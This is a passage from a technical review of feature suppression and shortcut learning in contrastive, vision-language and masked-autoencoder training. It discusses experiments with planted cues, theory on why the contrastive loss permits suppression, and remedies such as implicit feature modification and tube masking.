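| 10 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

With a 4-bit code, an encoder that also learned to recognize the picture could still lower its loss by up to 4.17. With 16 bits, it could gain only 0.015, so training has almost no reason to change it. The 60,000 handwritten digits in the first dataset amount to 15.9 bits, close to the bottom row. (The formula is slightly too high because it uses the average number of matching negatives. Averaging the loss itself gives 0.57 for 10 bits.)

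Higher temperatures make the loss saturate sooner. If unrelated images have a cosine similarity of 0 and the temperature is 0.2, each negative still contributes e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, times as much as a perfectly matched positive. With 1,023 negatives, the loss stays at about 2.07 even for an encoder that identifies every image. A 10-bit code brings the loss down to about 2.18, so it can fall by only another 0.12. At a temperature of 0.05, the same negatives contribute almost nothing, so the loss can still fall by the full 0.69. This may be why the small digit survived longer at the lower temperature.

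Larger batches postpone saturation, but each extra bit in the cue requires twice as many negatives. Chen, Luo and Li calculate that a 30-bit cue would require a batch of more than a billion images, more than most datasets contain. They also trained networks on images made only of random bits, using only the part of the loss that pushes representations apart. That part stopped improving after a few bits.

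The calculation explains why an encoder may stop learning once it has learned the code, but not why it learns the code before the picture. Chen, Luo and Li deliberately made the code easy to learn by giving each bit its own channel.

### Why an autoencoder was hardly affected

The added bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder of the same size. This kind of autoencoder adds random noise to its representation during training and keeps the representation close to a simple distribution.

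The autoencoder's task explains the difference, because it has to redraw the image from its representation. Storing the random number helps it redraw the extra channels but not the strokes of a digit, and errors in the strokes still increase its loss. In contrastive learning, the encoder only has to tell images apart, and the number may be enough for that.

Chen, Luo and Li reported this comparison for MNIST, where an autoencoder has little to reconstruct besides the digit. In photographs, it can use much of its representation for backgrounds and textures. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared reconstruction with matching views in linear models that can be solved exactly. Augmentations had to be chosen more carefully for matching views when the irrelevant features were weak, and for reconstruction when they were strong. In the paper's experiments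 on severely corrupted images, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden patches lost more accuracy than BYOL and DINO, which match views.

In their analysis, with enough data, the supervised model learned to ignore irrelevant features whatever the augmentations. The two self-supervised models did so only if the augmentations disturbed those features enough. The RandBit channels are an extreme case, because augmentation never changes them.

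### Numbers planted in images and captions

Contrastive learning can also match images with captions instead of matching two views of an image. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested whether suppression occurs there too. They gave each image its own number, drew that number across the top of the image in MNIST digits, and added it to the end of each of the image's five captions. A caption about a baseball player might end in "1 0 1 9 9 2".

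They trained two models on these pairs: VSE++, a small model that started from scratch, and CLIP, a much larger one that OpenAI had already trained on images and text from the web. They measured how well each model found the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score is the sum of six percentage success rates, so the maximum is 600. The table shows results on test data without planted numbers.

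| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and caption reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

After training with numbers, VSE++ did no better than guessing on test data without them. CLIP scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, so the numbers had displaced some of what it had already learned. When the test data also contained numbers, both models scored a perfect 600.

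To check whether the numbers did harm simply by cluttering the images or confusing the text encoder, Bleeker and colleagues put them only in the images or only in the captions, where they cannot help match a pair. CLIP's score did not fall, and VSE++'s fell only a little. They also varied how many different numbers they used, much as RandBit varies the number of bits. A single number shared by every pair did not lower CLIP's score, and scores fell as they used more distinct numbers.

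VSE++ may have learned something else despite scoring near zero. The test uses the similarity that training optimized, which could depend entirely on the numbers even if the representations still contained some information about the scene. Training a new classifier on the representations would have been a better check.

Caption reconstruction, the remedy in the last column, requires the caption's representation to predict a separate language model's representation of the same caption. It helped VSE++ most, which fits the autoencoder result, since a model cannot rebuild a caption's meaning from a number. But every score stayed well below the one for training without numbers. Another remedy, which weakens the features the model is currently using to tell pairs apart, raised CLIP's score on Flickr30k from 436.7 to 495.2 but left VSE++ at chance.

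### Suppression without planted cues

Chen, Luo and Li concede that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. As in Minderer's test, the planted cues are more reliable than most natural ones. The experiments therefore show that an easy feature can suppress a harder one, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

Some newer simulations have the same limitation. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated points from two classes that differ in two coordinates and added 16 coordinates of noise. A classifier using SimCLR's representation was right 58.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for their own loss and 50% for guessing, but these figures come from a single run. On real blood-cell images, their method correctly diagnosed 18 of 24 leukemia patients and SimCLR 16, a difference too small to show which method is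 better.

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) trained contrastive encoders on photographs of faces. The encoders learned features that reveal ethnicity but did poorly on age and gender. No augmentation could easily remove the ethnicity features without ruining the representation for tasks that need them. However, age may be harder to learn, so poor accuracy alone does not show that another feature suppressed it.

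In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) trained a model to match sounds with text. After Tonmoy added a large amount of speech, much of it single spoken words, the model's accuracy at recognizing keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, while its accuracy at recognizing emotion in speech fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. The model could match most recordings with their text from the words alone, so representing tone of voice helped little.

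Two further experiments support this explanation:

- **Fixed sentences.** Tonmoy fine-tuned the model on 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same 12 sentences with different emotions. Accuracy on emotion rose to 50.8%, and keyword accuracy fell only to 84.5%, so the model had room for both.
- **Captions that name emotions.** Fine-tuning on 29,428 varied clips whose captions mentioned emotions or vocal sounds such as laughter left emotion accuracy unchanged. A model can match "a man yelling, ducks nearby" by listening for the ducks.

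The clips in these experiments differ in more than their captions, so Tonmoy also retrained on the varied clips after reducing their captions until they differed only in emotion. Emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points. The gain is unsurprising, because training with such captions is close to supervised emotion recognition. But it shows that the recordings already contained the emotion information and that the model had not learned it while there was an easier way to match clips to captions.

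Ordinary captions can contain a shortcut similar to Bleeker's numbers. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that long captions usually open with a summary of the picture. They tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such captions. Its retrieval score fell by 9.7% when they swapped the first and fourth sentences, and by 17.1% when they deleted the first. Deleting the summary also removes information, so the swap is better evidence that the model relied on the opening. CLIP already favored the beginning of a text before this fine-tuning, so the long captions preserved the bias rather than creating it.

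In medical imaging, a model can start using a shortcut after it has learned useful features. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that match chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Many patients have the same findings, so several reports in a batch may fit one image. If *m* reports fit equally well, a model that uses only the medical findings cannot bring its loss below log *m*. This is the saturation formula with shared findings in place of a shared code. To go lower, the model must use something that links an image to its own report, such as a marker on the film or the report's wording.

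Gao and colleagues tested this on synthetic scenes of simple objects, where they could calculate log *m* exactly. Accuracy peaked when the loss was near that value and declined as the loss fell further. On real X-rays, accuracy also rose and then fell while the loss kept improving. Between the peak and the end of training, the share of cases in which the model correctly located an enlarged heart dropped from 39.4% to 21.3%, and its attention shifted toward markers and medical devices. A supervised network with the same architecture did not decline in this way, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

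## Why the contrastive loss allows feature suppression, and training methods against it

Chen, Luo and Li attributed suppression to saturation, meaning that an encoder trained with a limited number of negatives can hardly lower its loss further once it has found a distinctive enough cue. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Joshua Robinson and colleagues proved that suppression is possible even with unlimited negatives, because an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring a feature completely.

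### Suppressing and distinguishing a feature

Robinson and colleagues describe each image by several independent features, such as color, shape and texture. The encoder maps the image to a point on a sphere. To define suppression, they fix one feature, such as color, and let the others vary at random. The encoder suppresses color if the distribution of images over the sphere is the same for every color. It distinguishes color if images of different colors never land on the same part of the sphere.

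Many encoders neither suppress a feature nor fully distinguish it. For example, a representation may reveal the color of most images but not all. Wu and colleagues, who tested their method on leukemia diagnosis, define suppression much more broadly. They count a feature as suppressed if no linear function of the representation recovers it exactly. By that definition, nearly every real encoder suppresses something, and a feature can count as suppressed even if a nonlinear classifier could recover it perfectly. Most experiments report accuracy in linear evaluation, which shows how far a feature is suppressed.

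### Different encoders with the same minimum loss

As the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss, minus a constant that doesn't depend on the encoder, approaches

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^{+})\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^{+})\cdot f(x^{-})/\tau}$$

where *x* and *x*⁺ are two views of one image and *x*⁻ is a view of another. The first term is zero when both views get the same representation. The second is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly. Neither term depends on which feature decides where an image goes.

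Suppose every picture shows an arrow with a random direction and a random hue from a color wheel. Hue and direction are both angles, so either can serve as a position on a circle. One encoder could place each picture by its hue and ignore the direction, while another could do the opposite. Both would give the two views of a picture the same representation and cover the circle evenly, so they would reach the same minimum loss, although each suppresses the feature that the other encodes.

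Robinson's proof extends this to any number of features. It assumes that the features are independent, that each is evenly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the representation, and that two different images never produce the same view. The last assumption is strong because it implies that an encoder could in principle always recover the original image from a view, so no augmentation could hide a feature. In practice, turning a photograph gray does hide its hues. The result therefore shows that the loss permits suppression, but it cannot explain why color distortion helps, and it leaves open which of the equally good encoders training will find.

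### Training may favor simple solutions

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, by Yihao Xue and colleagues, offers a partial answer. They studied a linear encoder, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. Each example has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of many irrelevant features, such as a grass or forest background. Like InfoNCE, their loss rewards similarity between views of one example and penalizes similarity between different examples, but it is easier to analyze.

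They proved that when the encoder has too few outputs to represent every feature, some solutions with the lowest loss still include the class feature. But the solution with the smallest weights (the minimum-norm solution) keeps only the features that vary most across the data. Suppose the variances are 0.9 for background, 0.8 for fluffiness, 0.6 for class and 0.5 for another irrelevant feature. With three outputs, the minimum-norm solution uses one for a constant term and the other two for background and fluffiness. It would need a fourth output to include class.

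Xue and colleagues use a supervised version of the loss to sketch why such different solutions can have the same training loss. Their inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, so the weights can change in many directions without affecting the loss on the training data. Some of those changes make the encoder respond to an extra feature in new data, but they also make the weights larger, so the minimum-norm solution leaves them out.

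If training tends to find solutions with small weights, that would explain why it suppresses features that the loss would allow it to keep. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent, the usual training method, has this tendency, but they do not prove it for contrastive learning. Researchers still disagree about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favors, even in related problems that are easier to study.

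Their neural network experiments fit the prediction that more outputs help. On CIFAR-100 images with one added random bit, a wider network with a larger representation raised accuracy on the 100 categories from 11.67% to 38.51%. The wider network also had more general capacity, so some of this gain may not come from reduced suppression. On handwritten digits with 15 added bits, a larger representation did not solve the problem.

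A further theorem assumes that every example has its own irrelevant feature and that augmentation disturbs the class feature but not the irrelevant one. Under these assumptions, the minimum-norm solution ignores the class no matter how many outputs the encoder has, so widening the encoder is no substitute for an augmentation that disrupts the irrelevant feature.

Labels can also help. When Xue and colleagues added a supervised contrastive loss, accuracy on digits with random bits rose from 61.21% to 79.37%. This method requires labels for the features to be kept.

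### Why augmentation is needed

Xue compares finished solutions, whereas Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, followed a small neural network through training. Each of their inputs combines a few meaningful features with dense noise. The features are drawn from a long list, and each one also appears in many other examples. The noise affects every pixel, is much larger in total than the features, and differs in every example.

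Without augmentation, the two views in a positive pair are identical, so their noise matches perfectly. The noise is also strong and hardly resembles the noise in any negative, which makes it an ideal cue. Wen and Li proved that the network reaches a very low loss with a representation that depends almost entirely on the noise. A linear classifier trained on that representation fails to predict labels that depend on the meaningful features, however many labeled examples it gets.

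Their augmentation randomly divides the pixels into two halves and gives one half to each view, doubling the remaining values to compensate. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the noise no longer helps to match the views. A meaningful feature remains in both views because it is spread over many pixels. For example, if a feature has a value of 0.1 at each of 100 pixels, a detector with a weight of 0.1 at each of them gives a response of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the whole image. If each view keeps 50 of those pixels, with their values doubled to 0.2, the response to each view is also 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.

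Wen and Li call this principle feature decoupling. They proved that a network trained with this augmentation learns the meaningful features and largely ignores the noise. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, and they adjusted some of its parameters by hand during training to simplify the analysis.

They also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and visualized what individual neurons responded to. With cropping alone, many neurons responded to mixtures of color. When color distortion was added, the pictures showed clearer edges and shapes. This supports Chen and colleagues' conjecture about color histograms, although the pictures don't measure how much the encoder relied on color.

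Wen and Li's model defines the noise as useless and assumes that augmentation leaves every meaningful feature intact. Real augmentations often leave several useful features, any of which could be used to match the views. Xue's argument about simplicity applies to the competition among these features.

### Color, shape and texture in Trifeature

Robinson and colleagues studied such competition with Trifeature, a collection of 100,000 artificial images. Each image shows an object with one of ten colors, ten shapes and ten textures, and the collection includes every combination. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings, without color distortion, and used linear evaluation to measure how well each encoder had learned each feature.

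Encoders with a lower contrastive loss were better at predicting color but worse at predicting shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with added digits, those with a lower loss were likewise better at recognizing the digits but worse at recognizing objects.

The researchers varied how hard the contrastive task was across the 33 encoders. They made it harder by lowering the temperature or by using hard negative sampling, in which a higher β gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the anchor. With a high temperature or a low β, the encoders learned color well but shape and texture badly. On harder tasks, they learned shape and texture better and color worse.

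The correlation with the loss is not evidence independent of this trade-off. Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to compare the encoders fairly, but an encoder trained at 0.5 had been optimized for that measure, while one trained at 0.05 had not. The correlation therefore partly reflects the choice of temperature. It still shows that picking the encoder with the lowest loss would have favored color over the other features.

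On the photographs with digits, training in the easiest settings left linear evaluation accuracy on objects below that of the untrained network, so it had removed information about objects that random weights preserved.

### Why hard negatives trade one feature for another

A second result from Robinson and colleagues explains the trade-off. Suppose the anchor, its positive and all its negatives always share a color, which can differ between groups. Color then cannot help pick out the positive, so the encoder must use other features. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under their earlier assumptions, every encoder with the lowest loss on such groups suppresses color.

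The loss actively discourages the encoder from keeping color. To separate a group of red images as well as possible, the encoder has to spread them evenly over the whole sphere, and it must do the same with a group of blue images. Red and blue images then have identical distributions, which is the definition of suppression. Reserving part of the sphere for each color would leave less room to separate the images within a group.

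Hard negatives create a milder version of this situation. For an encoder that relies on color, the hardest negatives are images with nearly the same color as the anchor. Concentrating training on them forces the encoder to learn shape or texture, but can also lead it to discard color.

### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues train the encoder on the ordinary task and a harder version of it at the same time. In the harder version, an adversary weakens the features the encoder currently uses to tell the positive from the negatives. This method, which they call implicit feature modification, changes the representations, whereas Minderer's lens and Tamkin's viewmaker change the input images.

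The anchor's representation is **v**, the positive's is **v**⁺, and the *k*-th negative's is **v**ₖ. All have length 1, so the anchor's similarity to the positive is *s*⁺ = **v** · **v**⁺, and its similarity to the *k*-th negative is *s*ₖ = **v** · **v**ₖ. The adversary moves each candidate by a distance of at most ε to raise the loss as much as possible.

The loss depends on the candidates only through their similarities to the anchor. The fastest way to lower the positive's similarity is to move it directly away from **v**, and the fastest way to raise a negative's similarity is to move it toward **v**. The best moves are therefore **v**⁺ − ε**v** and **v**ₖ + ε**v**. Because **v** · **v** = 1, the new similarities are

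$$\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{v}^{+} - \varepsilon\mathbf{v}) = s^{+} - \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_k + \varepsilon\mathbf{v}) = s_k + \varepsilon$$

Substituting them into InfoNCE gives

$$\ell_{\varepsilon} = -\log \frac{\exp((s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp((s_k+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

The encoder trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The adversary's best move has an exact formula, so the method needs no second network and adds almost no computation.

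In the earlier example, the positive had a similarity of 0.8, the negatives had 0.3 and −0.2, and the temperature was 0.5. With ε at 0.1, the similarities become 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.4, 0.8 and −0.2, whose exponentials are 4.055, 2.226 and 0.819. The probability of the positive falls from 0.665 to 4.055/7.100, or 0.571, and the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.56. Training uses the average of the two losses, which is about 0.48 for this anchor.

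The effect is larger when the ordinary loss is close to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities give an ordinary loss of 0.007 and a modified loss of 0.049, about seven times as much. An encoder that can already pick out the positive therefore has more loss left to reduce.

The formula also suggests that the method should help most when a shortcut only just solves the task, and much less when the shortcut carries more information than it needs to identify every image. Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by the positive's term shows that the adversary multiplies the weight of every negative, relative to the positive, by *e*^(2ε/τ). With ε and τ both at 0.1, the factor is 7.4, which is equivalent to including each negative about seven times. In the idealized saturation formula from the previous section, this has the same effect as shortening the shared code by about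 three bits.

### Benchmark and medical results

On Trifeature, implicit feature modification improved recognition of color, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On photographs with planted digits, it improved object recognition only slightly but did not harm digit recognition.

The gains on ordinary photographs were small. Robinson and colleagues added the method to an improved version of MoCo and trained it on 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with ε at 0.05, and to 80.7% with ε at 0.2. On four other datasets, using both SimCLR and MoCo, accuracy averaged 76.0% with the modified loss alone and 75.9% with the ordinary loss. Combining the two losses worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the model learns partly different features from each.

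They also trained encoders on chest CT scans from 9,180 people in a study of chronic lung disease, then fitted linear models to the representations to predict lung function and other outcomes. With ε at 0.1, the improvement was mostly in lung function. The share of variation explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615 for one measure of how much air a person can breathe out in a second, and from 0.661 to 0.691 for a related measure. Accuracy in grading one type of emphysema fell from 55.7% to 55.3%, and accuracy in grading breathlessness stayed at 50.4%.

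None of these real datasets has a known shortcut, so the gains don't show that the encoders had been suppressing a particular feature. Robinson and colleagues also note that their method gives no direct way to identify what the adversary removed. To get some idea, they altered the representation of a car photograph and found the real photograph whose representation was closest to the result. After a small change, the closest photograph showed another car of similar color and pose, and after a large change it showed a different type of vehicle. They do not expect the method to work well against pixel-level shortcuts, for which altering the input is more suitable.

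### Multistage training

Another way to address the trade-off is to let one encoder learn color and train another to learn what the first one missed. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) did this in stages in *Learning the Unlearned*. They trained an ordinary contrastive encoder and clustered its representations. If the encoder had mainly learned color, each cluster would contain images of similar color. They then trained a new encoder with negatives only from the anchor's own cluster, where color would be of little use for telling the anchor from the negatives. A third stage used negatives that shared a cluster with the anchor in both earlier stages. Finally, they joined the representations from all three encoders.

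This uses Robinson's result about shared features. Each new encoder may lose what earlier ones learned, but the joined representation still contains it.

The table shows linear evaluation accuracy on Trifeature, on CelebA face photographs, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a random handwritten digit in an extra channel. Feature dropout is the method by Tamkin and colleagues that alters input images.

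| Method | Trifeature, shape | CelebA, smiling | CIFAR-10 object | Added digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81% | 75% | 29% | 98% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 70% | 11% | 99% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Multistage training | 100% | 79% | 87% | 99% |

Implicit feature modification nearly eliminated feature suppression on Trifeature but left object recognition at chance when a digit was added. This fits the limit its formula suggests, since a digit image drawn from tens of thousands carries about 16 bits of information. Feature dropout recovered most of the object information but lost some accuracy on digits and on all three Trifeature features.

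Multistage training had the best average, but it used three encoders and three times as many training epochs as SimCLR. Joining encoders can raise accuracy by itself, as Zini and colleagues found with two identical ones. A further test by Zhang and colleagues makes it unlikely that this explains the gain here. With only two clusters per stage, the individual encoders represented the digits and not the photographs for several stages, then one abruptly switched to the objects. Adding encoders did not help until the clusters were specific enough to make the digit useless for telling their images apart.

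The number of stages is limited because each one divides the data further. Three rounds of sorting into five clusters create up to 125 groups, and each group needs enough images to fill a batch.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP and tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP encodes similarly but that differ in details such as which way a rabbit is facing. After three further stages of training on 12 million image–caption pairs, the average score rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. The score for state and condition rose from 26.7% to 73.3%, while that for orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Each of these categories seems to contain only about 15 questions, since the scores move in steps of 6.7 points.

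The first additional stage alone reached 29.6%, so most of the gain came in that stage. Zhang and colleagues don't compare this with ordinary further training on the same captions, which might have provided some of the improvement. The combined image encoder has 75% more parameters than the original.

### Replacing the contrastive loss

Some newer methods change the loss itself. For their method, Wu and colleagues treat each image in a batch as a class with two members, its two views. They compute one matrix, Σ_W, that describes how the representations vary between views of the same image and another, Σ_B, that describes how they vary between images. The encoder maximizes a regularized version of

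$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B\right)$$

This score takes the ratio of variation between images to variation within images along each independent direction in the representation, then adds up the ratios. Suppose the ratio is 50 along a direction that records color. Adding a direction for shape with a ratio of 2 raises the score to 52, even if color already identifies every image, whereas the InfoNCE loss would barely improve. But the encoder could gain just as much by raising the ratio for color from 50 to 52, so the score alone does not ensure that it learns shape. The guarantees Wu and colleagues prove depend on further assumptions about how the signals are scaled and how clearly the stronger ones stand out.

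*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates saturation on CIFAR-10. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero when each image had a different watermark in its corner, but fell much more slowly without watermarks. The paper proposes an objective based on conditional independence and reports that the resulting encoder does not have this problem.

Tonmoy improved emotion recognition by changing captions, and points out that most remedies adjust the loss or the choice of negatives but not the dataset. Like Minderer's lens, these methods work without information about which features a downstream task will need.

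### When the easy feature usually accompanies the useful one

The features in Robinson's theory are independent, but in many photographs features are correlated. Waterbirds, a benchmark for this problem, mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well self-supervised encoders recognize the exceptions. They trained a linear classifier on a balanced set of labeled images and reported worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

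They suspected that augmentation encourages reliance on the background, because a random change may disguise the bird more easily than its surroundings. To check, they trained classifiers to tell apart two groups of augmented images. The classifiers were wrong 25.3% of the time when the groups differed only in the kind of bird, and 11.2% of the time when they differed only in the background. Three other datasets showed the same pattern. Birds may be harder to tell apart than backgrounds even without augmentation, so these error rates don't isolate its effect.

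Balancing the groups during self-supervised training did not reliably help. On Waterbirds, three balancing methods changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.0 points. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a planted correlation, all three lowered it by 8.3 to 19.4 points. Balancing removes the correlation between bird and background, but an encoder can still match two views by their background.

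Hamidieh and colleagues therefore changed the encoder instead of the data. One view goes through the normal encoder, and the other goes through a copy with the smallest weights in its last layers set to zero. The encoder has to give both views similar representations. They hypothesize that zeroing these weights removes information about uncommon examples first, so the loss puts more weight on those examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy with SimSiam and SimCLR. MetaShift tests recognition in unusual contexts.

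| Dataset | SimSiam | SimSiam with pruning | SimCLR | SimCLR with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 45.5% | 59.3% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 43.8% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with a planted correlation | 43.4% | 61.4% | 36.5% | 40.4% |

The method needs no labels during pretraining and improved every score, though by very different amounts. On Waterbirds, the score of 56.3% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two kinds of bird. Pruning also barely changed how the representations grouped Waterbirds images by background. A classifier separating different birds on the same background had an error rate of 44.9% before pruning and 44.6% after. The reported scores come from the best settings found in a search, so a researcher who doesn't know which group is worst might choose less effective settings.

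### Separating content from style

In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) tried to store an unwanted feature separately instead of erasing it. Their method uses a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, so it addresses a different loss from InfoNCE.

They first trained a standard masked autoencoder on 100 ImageNet categories and tested it on ordinary photographs and on versions redrawn in artistic styles. Between 1,000 and 1,600 epochs, accuracy rose from 69.32% to 70.30% on the ordinary photographs but fell from 13.23% to 12.57% on the redrawn ones. They conclude that the encoder was trading general features for texture shortcuts. However, the fall is only 0.66 points, and the much larger gap between the two kinds of image was already present at 1,000 epochs.

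Their method redraws each training image in a random style. One encoder receives the redrawn image and learns to match the representation that a slowly updated copy of itself gives to the original. The average of the two representations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction **c** that stands for content. For a representation **z**, the method defines

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{content}} = (\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{c})\,\mathbf{c}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{style}} = \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}_{\text{content}}$$

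If **z** is (0.8, 0.6) and **c** is (1, 0), the content is (0.8, 0) and the style is (0, 0.6). A decoder then reconstructs both the original and the redrawn image, each from the visible patches and that image's style. Because the decoder receives the style separately, training puts less pressure on the encoder to mix it with content. The main experiments use two content directions instead of one.

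Fu and colleagues tested the encoder on kinds of pictures it had not seen in training. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 58.13%. A masked autoencoder with style transfer but no separation scored 52.73%, and a later version of SimCLR scored 50.06%. Removing the training step that matches the original and redrawn images lowered the encoder's score to 51.76%, so most of its advantage depended on that step.

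The method took 40% more GPU time than a standard masked autoencoder, and its results depended on which pictures supplied the styles. On quick line drawings from another benchmark, it reached 12.54%, compared with 15.69% for an older method. Encoders that started from ImageNet pretraining did much better on PACS, at up to 71.41%. Researchers also have to decide in advance that style is irrelevant, which would be wrong for a task such as identifying who painted a picture.

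## Masked patches, static backgrounds and point coordinates

Contrastive methods need augmentation to remove easy cues such as color. Masked prediction and next-frame prediction need much less augmentation, but they have their own shortcuts. A network can fill a small gap by extending nearby texture, represent a background that never changes, or work out an object's shape from the coordinates that mark where to predict.

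### Filling gaps in photographs

A masked autoencoder hides part of an image and learns to reconstruct the hidden part. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches and gave the encoder only the visible ones. A small decoder receives the encoder's output and a placeholder for each hidden patch, with a code for the patch's position. The decoder predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches. The researchers discard the decoder after pretraining.

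If only a few patches are missing, the network can fill a gap in a lawn by continuing the surrounding grass, without recognizing anything. A language model can likewise restore a missing piece of "eigenvalue" from the other pieces. Hiding more patches makes it harder to fill gaps from their neighbors. At BERT's masking rate of 15%, all four direct neighbors of a hidden patch are visible about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). At 75%, all four are visible only 0.4% of the time, and none are visible 32% of the time.

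He and colleagues found that masking 75% of each photograph worked well. As they hid more of each photograph, linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5%. Fine-tuned accuracy was much less sensitive to the masking ratio, and any ratio from 40% to 80% worked well. Every ratio they tried gave higher fine-tuned accuracy than the 82.5% of a network trained from scratch.

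Texture extension may not explain the whole rise in linear evaluation accuracy at higher masking ratios. Deepening the decoder from one block to eight, with the mask unchanged, raised accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% and barely affected fine-tuning. Kaiming He and colleagues think that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstructing pixels, and that a deeper decoder lets the encoder represent something more abstract. Some of the weakness at low masking ratios could likewise come from which layers store pixel detail.

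Their comparison of mask patterns is more direct evidence, because three of the four patterns hide the same share of the image.

| Mask | Share hidden | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 75% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Regular grid | 75% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Large blocks | 75% | 63.9% | 82.8% |
| Large blocks | 50% | 72.3% | 83.9% |

The grid keeps one patch in four at regular intervals, so each hidden patch touches a visible one, at least at a corner. Random masking leaves about 10% of hidden patches with no visible patch among their eight neighbors. The grid's lower score therefore fits the idea that models learn less from gaps that are easy to fill, although a regular grid also makes the inputs less varied. Masking 75% of the image in large blocks can make the task too hard by removing most of the evidence about what is missing. Noroozi and Favaro had similarly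 found that jigsaw puzzles worked best when they were neither too simple nor too ambiguous.

Masked autoencoders don't need color distortion. A color histogram can be enough to match two views of an image, but not to reconstruct a masked patch. Without any augmentation, accuracy was 65.7% with linear evaluation and 84.0% with fine-tuning. Random cropping raised these to 73.5% and 84.9%, but adding color jitter lowered them to 71.9% and 84.3%.

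### Hiding the same place in every frame

In video, a network can often fill in a masked patch by copying it from the next frame. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) countered this in *VideoMAE* by hiding 90% of each clip with the same mask on every frame, a method they call tube masking.

The network divides 16 frames into blocks two frames deep, so each place in the picture appears at eight time steps. Hiding 90% of the blocks at random leaves a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) that a hidden block's place is visible at one or more of the other seven steps. Where nothing moves, the network can fill in the hidden block by copying the visible one. Tube masking prevents this by hiding the same places throughout the clip.

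The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on Something-Something V2, whose action categories depend on motion, and on Kinetics.

| Mask | Share hidden | Something-Something V2 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes | 90% | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Tubes | 75% | 68.0% | 79.8% |
| Random blocks | 90% | 68.3% | 79.5% |
| Whole frames | 87.5% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| No pretraining | – | 32.6% | 68.8% |

Hiding whole frames worked worst. It leaves two complete frames from which the network can copy any static part of the scene. But two frames also show very little movement, so the encoder may have had too little information to learn about motion. The comparison between tubes and random blocks is less confounded, and tubes outperformed random blocks by only 1.3 and 0.5 points. Masking at a ratio of 90% already removes most opportunities for easy copying. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video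 Representation Learners* (2026) reports a similar gain of about 1% from tube masking with a different design.

Tube masking works only when the scene is nearly still, since a moving hand can leave the masked area and become visible in another frame. *MGMAE* (2023) therefore uses optical flow to move the mask with the content.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

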